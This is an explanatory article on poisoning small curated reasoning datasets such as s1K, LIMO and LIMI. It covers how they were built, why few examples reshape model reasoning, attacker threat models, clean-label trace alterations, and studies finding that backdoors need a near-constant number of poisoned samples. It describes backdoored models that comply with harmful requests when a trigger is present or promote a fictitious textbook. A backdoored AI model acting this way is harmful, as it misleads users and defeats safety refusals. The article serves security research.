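# Poisoning small curated reasoning datasets such as s1K and LIMO

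## What is a small curated reasoning dataset, and what would it mean to poison one?

A small curated reasoning dataset is a public collection of roughly a thousand hard questions, each with a step-by-step solution. Developers use it to teach an existing language model to reason at length before it answers. The two best known, s1K with 1,000 examples and LIMO (from "less is more") with 817, appeared in early 2025. Data poisoning, a concern older than language models, is the deliberate alteration of training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wishes. In these datasets, each example makes up about a tenth of one percent of the whole, anyone can download the files, and developers can train many models on a single set. The question is how few examples an attacker would have to alter.

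### Models, traces and training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. After "the capital of France is", it gives "Paris" a high probability. It generates text by choosing one token after another. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of text. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that the model drafts new ones in the same form.

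In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every example pairs an input with the output that the developer wants. If q is the input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired output, training adjusts the weights so as to lower the quantity

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. The quantity falls as the model becomes likelier to reproduce the example. Every token of the output contributes one term. The digits of a final answer have no special standing, and a stray remark in the middle of the working counts as much, token for token, as the result.

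A reasoning trace is everything written between the question and the final answer. A model asked how many positive divisors 360 has might write that 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, that the exponent of 2 in a divisor can take four values, the exponent of 3 three and the exponent of 5 two, that this gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors, and that it should check the factorisation again. Then it gives the answer, 24. Traces in the public reasoning datasets are often much longer, running to thousands of tokens, with false starts and second thoughts left in.

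Writing a thousand reasoning traces by hand is tedious, so the builders of these datasets mostly take the traces from a stronger model. Fine-tuning one model, the student, to reproduce traces written by another, the teacher, is called reasoning distillation. For example, when a developer trains one of Alibaba's Qwen models on solutions from Google's Gemini, Gemini is the teacher and Qwen is the student.

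A developer with only a thousand examples will usually train for more than one epoch, which is a complete pass over the set. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained for 15 epochs, so they trained the model on each example 15 times. Each time a model is trained on a poisoned example counts as one exposure, so an attacker who alters a single trace in such a small set may get many exposures.

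### The making of s1K

s1K began as 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most came from existing collections of competition mathematics and exam problems, and a few came from two small sets that s1K's builders assembled themselves. They sent every question to Gemini Thinking Experimental, a Google model that displayed its reasoning, and saved the reasoning trace and answer. They then cut the collection down in three stages.

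To filter for quality, the builders dropped questions on which the request to Gemini had failed and examples with formatting faults, such as references to missing images. That left 51,581 questions. To filter for difficulty, they gave each question to two Qwen models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion, and removed any question that either model solved. They reasoned that a question an ordinary model can solve has little to teach a student model of the same family. Using two models also made it less likely that an easy question would survive because one model happened to get it wrong. This stage removed more than half of the remaining questions and left 24,496.

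The last stage selected for diversity. Another language model sorted the questions by subject. The builders then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, with the odds weighted towards questions with long traces because they took length as a sign of difficulty. They stopped at 1,000 questions across about 50 subjects, an average of 20 per subject. An attacker interested in a single subject may find only a couple of dozen traces on it in the whole set.

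None of these stages tested whether the argument in a trace was sound. The builders also kept the many traces that ended in a wrong answer. They wanted to show the student model what patient reasoning looks like, and a trace could do that even if its answer was wrong.

Soon afterwards, the same group released s1K-1.1, which keeps the 1,000 questions but replaces every trace with a new one from DeepSeek R1, an openly released reasoning model. Tampering with a trace in one set would therefore not affect the other.

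### The two versions of LIMO

LIMO exists in an original version of February 2025 and a revision of July 2025, and published figures for "LIMO" may refer to either.

To build the original LIMO dataset, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They first removed those that a small mathematical Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. They then gave the rest to much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, and kept only the problems that these models also failed often enough over repeated attempts. Finally, they sampled from the remaining problems to balance branches of mathematics and levels of difficulty and to avoid near-duplicates, which left 817 problems.

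Ye and colleagues collected official solutions where they existed and added others written by human experts and reasoning models. They checked the final answers, then chose among the candidate solutions using fixed rules, a language model and their own reading. They looked for clear organisation, explained transitions between steps, and checks of the work within the solution. People had therefore looked at much of the original LIMO, which can't be assumed of most training data.

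The revised version is smaller and was selected more mechanically. Ye and colleagues reduced the same kind of starting pool to 2,125 problems, took traces from only three reasoning models, and scored each trace by its length and its counts of certain words, such as those that signal checking or tentativeness. They ranked the problems by their highest-scoring trace and kept the top 800. Because the score measures style, a badly reasoned trace written in the right style would score well.

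The student model in both cases was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It scored 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, after training on the original 817 examples, and 63.3% after training on the revised set of 800. The project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), dates the release of the new set to 30 July 2025 and still links to the old one, so both remain available. The difference in size hardly affects calculations about poisoning, since eight altered traces are about 1% of either set.

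### Poisoned samples, backdoors and clean labels

Most of the vocabulary of poisoning comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort images or files into categories. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has collected this vocabulary in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It defines data poisoning as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, for example by rewriting five records in a public file. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its weights, and might edit the weights before passing the model on. Because s1K and LIMO are datasets, only data poisoning applies to them.

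A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and relabelled them as a category of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that category and handled other images normally. In a language model, the trigger could be an odd phrase that makes the model give wrong answers to arithmetic problems it would otherwise solve correctly.

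In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. NIST uses the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared collection but antivirus software labels them as harmful or harmless. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to reasoning data. Its attacker changes only the reasoning trace and leaves the question and the correct final answer alone. In the example about divisors, the question about 360 and the answer 24 would stay the same and only the working would change, so checking the answers against an answer key would not reveal the tampering.

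The analogy with clean-label attacks on image classifiers is looser than the shared name suggests. A clean-label attacker on an image classifier can change only the input, not the label that the classifier learns to produce. A reasoning trace is part of the output the student learns to reproduce, and it is usually far longer than the answer that follows it. An attacker who can alter only traces therefore still writes nearly all of what the altered example teaches. NIST observes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that also change labels, but that observation comes from classifiers, and there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for traces.

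Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If a model has learned to recommend a certain product and does so in 20 of 50 test conversations, the ASR is 40%. This figure means little without the same rate for a clean model, which may also recommend a popular product sometimes.

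### The attacker

The attacker considered here can alter a few traces but takes no part in the training. In the scenario Chaudhari and colleagues describe, the attacker takes a legitimate reasoning dataset, changes some of the traces, and uploads the result to a public site such as Hugging Face or GitHub, where other people find it and fine-tune their own models on it. Chaudhari and colleagues count about 2,000 monthly downloads for s1K and about 76,000 for OpenThoughts-114k, a larger dataset.

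The set consists of m triples (q, c, r), where q is a question, c is a trace and r is a final answer. The attacker picks p of them and changes each from (q, c, r) to (q, c*, r), where c* is an altered trace. The number p is the poison count, and p divided by m is the poison share. Ten altered traces are a poison share of 1% in s1K but only 0.01% in a set of 100,000. Chaudhari and colleagues define success with a function that returns 1 when a response shows the intended behaviour and 0 when it does not. The attacker tries to maximize the function's average over the target questions, which is the ASR written as a fraction.

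The attacker knows that the victims will use supervised fine-tuning and which subject the attack is aimed at, and can see from existing public datasets what a normal trace looks like. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which model the victim will train, how large it is, how fast or for how many epochs the training will run, or whether the victim will later train the model on other data. The attacker also cannot interfere with the model once it is in use, which rules out attacks that plant misleading worked examples in a finished model's prompt and leave its weights unchanged.

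An attacker who publishes an entire dataset could in principle alter every trace in it, but altering more traces raises the risk of discovery. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore limit the poison share to about 1% in most of their experiments. They also require that the poisoned set still improve a student's scores on standard tests, since few people would use a set that made models worse. An attacker could conceivably also poison a dataset through one of the collections its builders draw from, and might then control only a handful of examples, regardless of the risk of discovery. In either case, the quantity of interest is the smallest p that works, which depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

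### Three aims

One aim is a backdoor in the strict sense, a behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues mention an earlier attack, BoT, that made a model skip its reasoning entirely when the question contained a trigger. Such attacks are easy to conceal, because a model that misbehaves only on a secret phrase will pass any test that does not contain the phrase. NIST points out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in its survey that require control over the inputs at the time of use as well as the training data. An attacker might type the trigger into a chatbot, or hide it in a document that the model will later read. To show that the trigger causes the behaviour, a fair measurement includes both the ASR with the trigger present and the rate of the same behaviour without it.

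Triggered attacks are also hard to combine with clean labels. To tie a behaviour to a phrase, the attacker normally has to add that phrase to the training questions. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the earlier attacks on reasoning models that reached high success rates relied on samples that combined a trigger, a corrupted trace and a wrong answer. Anyone who compared the altered dataset with its sources, or just checked the answers, would have a fair chance of noticing.

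An attacker can also bias a model on one topic, so that it leans a certain way whenever the subject comes up, without a secret phrase. For example, Chaudhari and colleagues built one model that promotes a fictitious textbook to people who ask how to study organic chemistry, and another that wrongly treats aromaticity, a kind of chemical stability, as a property of benzene-like rings alone. The nearest category in the NIST taxonomy is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small, chosen set of inputs. The boundary with backdoors is not sharp, since a topic can itself serve as a trigger. In practice, any user can set off a topical bias by asking an ordinary question, whereas a secret phrase is used by the attacker or an accomplice. A topical bias therefore reaches more people and is easier to stumble upon, although a user who sees one slanted recommendation will seldom suspect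 the training data.

The remaining aim is a general loss of accuracy or of safety. NIST uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that degrade a model indiscriminately, and notes that the damage usually shows up in standard performance measures. This makes lowering accuracy a poor aim for an attack on a reasoning set, because developers fine-tune on s1K or LIMO to raise their scores on mathematics tests, run those tests at once, and abandon a set that lowers the scores. A handful of bad traces would probably not lower them much anyway, given how many wrong answers s1K contained from the start. A loss of safety is harder to detect. A model that has become more likely to help with dangerous requests may solve competition problems as well as before, so a developer who tests only mathematics will not notice the change. Researchers can measure a loss of safety with a separate ASR, the percentage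 of harmful requests that the model complies with, and a loss of accuracy as the difference between two test scores.

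## Why can about a thousand examples change how a model reasons?

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the thousand worked solutions in s1K for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A thousand solutions are far too few to teach a model mathematics, so the usual explanation is that the model could already do most of the mathematics and the examples changed how it approaches problems. If so, a small set works by changing something general in the model, which would also make the set worth tampering with.

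### The elicitation hypothesis

Pretraining, the initial training on general text, covers trillions of tokens, and much of that text contains reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model already has the ability to reason after pretraining, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples "just activates it". They compare their result with LIMA, a 2023 project in which about 1,000 sample answers were enough to make a general model respond the way users prefer.

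Ye and colleagues develop this idea into the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, which sets two conditions. The model must have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the examples must show in detail how to use it, so that the model learns to spend many tokens on a problem before it answers. Under this hypothesis, the number of examples needed to draw out the model's existing ability depends on its knowledge and the quality of the examples, not on the difficulty of the task. They think this became possible only recently. By their account, Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in all, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone.

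LIMO tested the role of pretraining by training two models on the same 817 examples. One was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the other was Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but weaker pretraining in mathematics and code. The older model scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME and the newer one 57.1%. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, they scored 60.4% and 94.8%. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But the examples seem unlikely to have supplied the newer model's ability, since they did so little for the older one.

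Letting a model try a problem many times also shows what it could already do. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had several models write 128 answers to each of a set of olympiad problems, and used a perfect grader to pick out a right answer if there was one. They then fine-tuned the models on 17,000 reasoning traces. A fine-tuned model's single answer was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 answers from the same model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had mostly helped the models solve on the first try problems they could already solve in several tries. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight tries, gained little from the same traces.

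Li and colleagues also got nearly all of the improvement with LoRA, updating fewer than 5% of the weights. Earlier studies had found LoRA poor at adding knowledge, so this result too suggests that the traces add little knowledge.

### How much the choice of examples matters

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their selection by training the same model on other sets drawn from the same pool of 59,000 questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. The brackets in the table give the 95% confidence interval for the difference from s1K, in percentage points.

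| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 (−27 to −3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |

Training took 394 processor-hours on the full pool and 7 on s1K, and the intervals show no clear difference between their scores. The two sets may still not be equally good, because the AIME interval is consistent with the full pool being 20 points better.

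The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The model trained on the selected thousand examples solved 15, the one trained on a random thousand solved 11, and the one trained on the full pool solved 16. The intervals account for chance in which problems were on the test, but not in the training run or the draw of the random thousand. On the two larger tests, the intervals for the gap between the random and selected sets reach zero, so the evidence for careful selection is mainly a difference of four AIME problems. The score before training is also uncertain, since Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% on the AIME and Ye and colleagues measured 16.5% for the same model.

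Training on a small set of examples can improve a model outside the set's subject and language. LIMO's 817 examples are all mathematics problems, and none is in Chinese. After Ye and colleagues trained a model on them, its score rose from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA, though only from 41.2% to 44.9% on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems. On four mathematics tests written in Chinese, it rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on a national high-school competition, from 48.2% to 73.4% on graduate entrance examinations, from 56.7% to 76.2% on primary-school problems, and from 72.1% to 81.0% on the college entrance examination. The average over all ten tests rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. The abstract of *LIMO* reports a gain of 40.5 points, but that is relative to a model trained on 100,000 examples from another collection, which did worse than the original model.

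Training on a few hundred mathematics problems can change how a model answers chemistry questions or questions in another language. Finding out whether a planted bias would spread as widely requires a separate experiment.

### Copying a format

These results may instead show only that the student copies a style of writing, in which it writes at length, hedges, rechecks earlier steps, and then stops and gives an answer.

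One of LIMO's experiments fits this reading fairly well. Ye and colleagues took 500 of their problems, collected solutions of varying quality, and sorted them into five levels. Top-level solutions were well organised, with explained steps and frequent checks, while bottom-level solutions listed a few steps without explanation. The model trained on the best solutions beat the one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500. Ye and colleagues credit the quality of the reasoning, but the models' answers also differed in length. Models trained on the two lowest levels wrote answers averaging 230 and 445 tokens, while those trained on the upper three wrote about 5,000. "Wait" was among the most common words in the answers of the upper three models, but not in those of the lower two. Because the better reasoning was also longer, we can't tell from this experiment which of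 the two helped.

When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on brief worked solutions, its score on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training it on long traces from a reasoning model instead raised the score to 89.2%. The brief solutions more likely taught the model to answer too quickly than erased its knowledge of mathematics.

The reasoning traces also affect scores more than they would if models learned mainly from the questions. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared three models trained on the s1K questions, each with traces from a different teacher. On the 2024 AIME, the models trained on traces from Gemini and DeepSeek R1 both scored 56.7%, and the model trained on traces from Claude 3.7 scored 40.0%. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained on Gemini's traces scored 26.7% and the one trained on R1's scored 60.0%. These tests again have at most 30 problems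 each, but a 33-point difference between models trained on the same questions is still large.

The subject of the questions seems to matter little. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the 2024 AIME problems into four grades of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets of R1 traces, each from a single branch of mathematics. Training on more than 500 traces of normal or greater length raised the model's accuracy on medium-difficulty problems from about 10% to about 90%, whichever branch the traces came from. Shorter traces, fewer traces or traces from Gemini produced worse results. Another language model rated about half of the trained models' solutions almost identical in strategy to R1's own and the rest mostly similar.

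Part of what a student model learns is to finish its responses. Even a model that reasons well can't give an answer if it never stops. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained for a single epoch finished only 24% of their responses within the length limit. Models trained for 32 epochs on a smaller set finished 89%, and accuracy rose as well.

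The student still has to copy more than surface features. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, described below, a student used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but its scores did not improve. The two readings also overlap. In both, the model already had the knowledge before fine-tuning, and a habit of checking for mistakes only helps a model that can recognise them.

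### Wrong content, intact structure

An attacker would most want to know how much of a trace can be false before anyone notices a drop in the scores. Li and colleagues came close to answering this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on damaged versions of 4,618 traces that led to correct answers. In some versions they changed the content, replacing the digits with random ones or removing sentences that contained words like "wait". For another version, they used an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers. In the rest they damaged the structure. They had a second language model cut each trace into steps, then shuffled some of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

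| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2 |
| Undamaged | 66.3 |
| All ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3, 57.2, 56.1 |
| Steps deleted (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3, 53.5, 49.5 |
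| Steps replaced (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7, 52.0, 44.5 |

(The published average for the untrained model is 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.)

A student can thus learn to reason from thousands of traces in which most of the numbers are wrong, but it learns almost nothing useful when sound steps are out of order. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of the student's answers opened with a word like "alternatively" or "wait", though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Replacing every step with one from another solution made the student perform worse than it did with no training.

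Students tolerate moderate damage to either the structure or the content of their training traces. In Li and colleagues' experiments, structural damage to a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as training only on wrong answers. Content still matters, since a student trained on traces with no correct digits could do practically nothing. These results are too weak to support their conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does.

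Other experiments also suggest that traces with wrong answers can be useful for training. Kopiczko and colleagues split a collection of traces by whether the final answer was right and trained Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on each half separately. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 29.3% on GPQA, while the model trained on right answers scored 37.3% and 23.4%. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which may be better practice. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering out doubtful answers in their much larger collection, but none clearly beat keeping everything, so they dropped the step. With their earlier collection, checking the answers had raised a 32-billion-weight model's score by about two points and lowered a 7-billion-weight model's by about three. An automatic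 grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in s1K as correct, and 63.0% in s1K-1.1.

A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the traces behind it are true. Li and colleagues' changes lowered scores by only a few points, and an attacker who altered the content of ten traces out of a thousand and kept their structure would do far less damage to the data. Dataset builders also have little reason to verify content, since verification takes effort and rarely raises scores.

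Students don't ignore the content of traces, so false content can still affect them. Kopiczko and colleagues measured how often a model's first choice for the next token matched the training trace. After 16 epochs, their three models matched it on 97.7% to 99.9% of tokens, and after 32 epochs on practically all of them. A student that has seen a wrong number that often will predict the wrong number in that place. The test scores probably survive because random errors have no pattern from which a model could learn a general rule. An attacker's alterations would be consistent with one another, which should make them easier to learn, although none of these experiments tested that.

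### The case for larger sets

Several groups have disputed the early papers' suggestion that a thousand good examples are as useful as any number. Sun and colleagues found that careful selection of a small set beat random selection by about one percentage point, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had found a gap of more than thirteen. Sun and colleagues had better measurements because they ran each AIME problem eight times and averaged the results. They also chose from a better pool, R1 traces with correct answers, and random selection does less harm when the pool is good.

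They found that more data helped most with the hard problems. Students trained on about 1,000 traces got roughly 25% of these right. Accuracy then rose with the logarithm of the number of traces, so that each doubling added about the same amount, until it levelled off near 65%. Sun and colleagues explain this with simple arithmetic. If a solution has n steps and the student gets step i right with probability sᵢ, independently of the others, it gets the whole problem right with probability

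s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

which shrinks quickly as n grows. They split one geometry problem into four steps and tested the LIMO model on each. It was right 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplied together, these give 19%, and on the full problem the model was right in one try out of eight. A thousand examples had taught it how to approach such a problem, but not how to carry out every step reliably.

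Guha and colleagues built a set of 1.2 million examples. They used it, at various sizes, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it produced better results than other public sets, including s1K-1.1 and LIMO. The model scored 15.0% on the 2024 AIME before training, 54.3% after training on 100,000 of their examples and 69.0% after training on all 1.2 million. The last score is higher than any achieved by training a model more than four times the size on s1K or either version of LIMO. The same 7B model scored only 14.3% after training on an earlier public set of 17,000 traces, so the success of a thousand examples with a 32-billion-weight model may not carry over to smaller ones.

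Kopiczko and colleagues (2026) held the total number of training updates fixed and varied how many different examples those updates covered. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher on AIME and GPQA after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. However, this comparison puts the larger set at a disadvantage, because few developers with 51,200 good traces would stop after one epoch. When the teacher was strong and they allowed four times as many updates, larger sets did better again, and the share of problems solved at least once in several tries rose from at most 55.0% to 66.6%. With a weak teacher, the extra training made the student worse.

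In practice, small sets get more repetition during training. Guha and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best and used 13 epochs for sets of under 1,000 examples and 5 for their larger ones.

### Small sets in 2026

The best version of the s1 model scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, while the leading models at the time scored higher, with 74.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 79.8% for DeepSeek R1. By late 2026, the leading models do so much better than this that AIME problems can no longer be used to tell them apart.

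Large developers don't rely on sets of a thousand either. Kopiczko and colleagues note that modern training pipelines use millions of fine-tuning examples. Small sets also seem to have a modest following, since s1K is far behind OpenThoughts-114k in the download counts from Chaudhari and colleagues. But researchers still train on a few hundred or a few thousand traces in 2026, as Kopiczko and colleagues did, because it is quick and cheap. For someone with one good open model, a narrow purpose and little money, a small set is still the obvious place to start.

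The approach has also spread to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools over many steps. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights, on just 78 examples. Each is a complete record of a programming or research task that a doctoral student and GPT-5 worked through together. The records average 42,400 tokens, and the longest is 152,000. On AgencyBench, a test of ten such tasks, the model's score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training instead on 10,000 examples from another public collection raised it only to 47.8%.

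That result is less general than it sounds. The tasks in AgencyBench are the same two kinds as the training examples, and the query that Xiao and colleagues print as an illustration, to build the board game Gomoku in stages, closely matches one of the benchmark's ten tasks. Their reported average for general ability rose from 43.0% to 57.2% after training, but that average includes AgencyBench. The average of the other seven scores rose from 42.1% to 45.6%, and the gain was only about one point when the model worked without the command-line tool used in training. So the 78 examples changed the model a great deal on tasks like those in the set and only slightly elsewhere. A set this small is still attractive to an attacker, because a single altered record would be 1.3% of it.

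## Does a larger dataset need more poisoned samples?

In October 2025, a group from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in experiments that a simple backdoor needed about the same number of poisoned samples however much clean data they added. This challenged the usual practice of measuring a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, which makes small datasets look exposed and large ones fairly safe. Others have since found the same for a few more behaviours. But the number needed varies a great deal from one behaviour to another, and for some attacks the share does matter.

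### Attacks measured as a percentage

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights and tried four attacks, each on separate models. Three used triggers meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain confidential instructions) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model in particular comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable.

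Zhang and colleagues then used clean data to turn the poisoned models into chatbots, first with SFT and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed because the models had never learned to answer such requests coherently, even before the clean training. The gibberish attack was the easiest, and still worked when the poison share was only 0.001%.

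If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, the attack gets harder as models grow. A common rule of thumb (Chinchilla-optimal training) is to pretrain on about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with ten times the weights gets ten times the text and requires ten times as much poison. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues thought even this was feasible. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a public snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. Still, a developer could expect each larger corpus to offer more protection.

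Zhang and colleagues' results couldn't show whether that expectation was right, because they pretrained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.001% of the data always meant poisoning a million tokens, so a fixed share was also a fixed amount.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

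They chose the gibberish attack because they could measure its success directly in a pretrained model. Such a model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so they could not test whether a trigger removes its refusals. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so it is low for fluent text and high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

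At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 came to about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with what an attacker would need to reach the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues assumed.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
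|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The number of poisoned documents needed is near-constant, but the effect of a given number still varies somewhat between models. In the charts that Anthropic published with its summary of the study, the perplexity curves for the runs with 500 poisoned documents rise almost together, starting after the models have processed roughly 100 to 125 of them. That may be why 100 documents were too few. In the runs with 250, the three larger models start to produce gibberish about halfway through training. The 600-million-weight model starts only about three quarters of the way through, and its final rise in perplexity is about half as large. The smallest model was therefore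 somewhat harder to poison, although the poisoned share of its training data was more than twenty times the largest model's. Nobody tested a count between 100 and 250, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

In most of these runs, the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so their size may have made the attack easier while the extra clean data made it harder, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. The extra runs on the smaller models varied the amount of data but kept model size fixed. In those runs, the gibberish appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents whether the model had half, the normal amount or twice the normal amount of text, though that is only a fourfold range. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence for someone choosing between a small and a large dataset to fine-tune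 a given model.

### Poisoned samples and training steps

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their more detailed tests on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions and the exact training settings. They resumed pretraining from the version saved halfway through. The trigger was supposed to make the model switch from English to German, a specific and coherent change that is a little closer than gibberish to what an attacker might want. They also measured how often the model stayed in English when the input had no trigger, and when it had only a similar phrase.

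Each training step adjusts the model's weights using one batch of examples, here 1,024. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned samples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Across all mixtures, the poison share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had about the same ASR, regardless of how much clean data came in between.

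The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when they filled more of each batch. Souly and colleagues guess that a model has to go through a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Fifty poisoned samples in one batch contribute to only one step, while fifty spread across fifty batches contribute to fifty. If the guess is right, the number of poisoned samples matters partly because it usually determines how many steps include any. The researchers leave the question open, and add that an attacker's samples would rarely be so concentrated in practice.

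In another test, Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step pretraining and trained each on batches of only poisoned samples. All three had a high ASR after four batches, so a model that had already processed four times as much clean data was no more resistant. Four batches contain about 4,100 samples, which is a lot for a simple backdoor. That would also make sense if the limit were the number of training steps rather than the number of poisoned samples.

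### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests, comply when a trigger followed the request. Each training set contained harmless instructions, some poisoned samples, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained for one epoch, and repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples and changed little with the amount of clean data.

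The backdoor was also precise. Souly and colleagues closely examined one model they had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with an incorrect phrase similar to the trigger. Its accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%. The fine-tuning data was apparently poorly suited to this test, with or without the poison.

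They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, although the attack needed more poisoned samples than it did on Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models, so they couldn't determine why.

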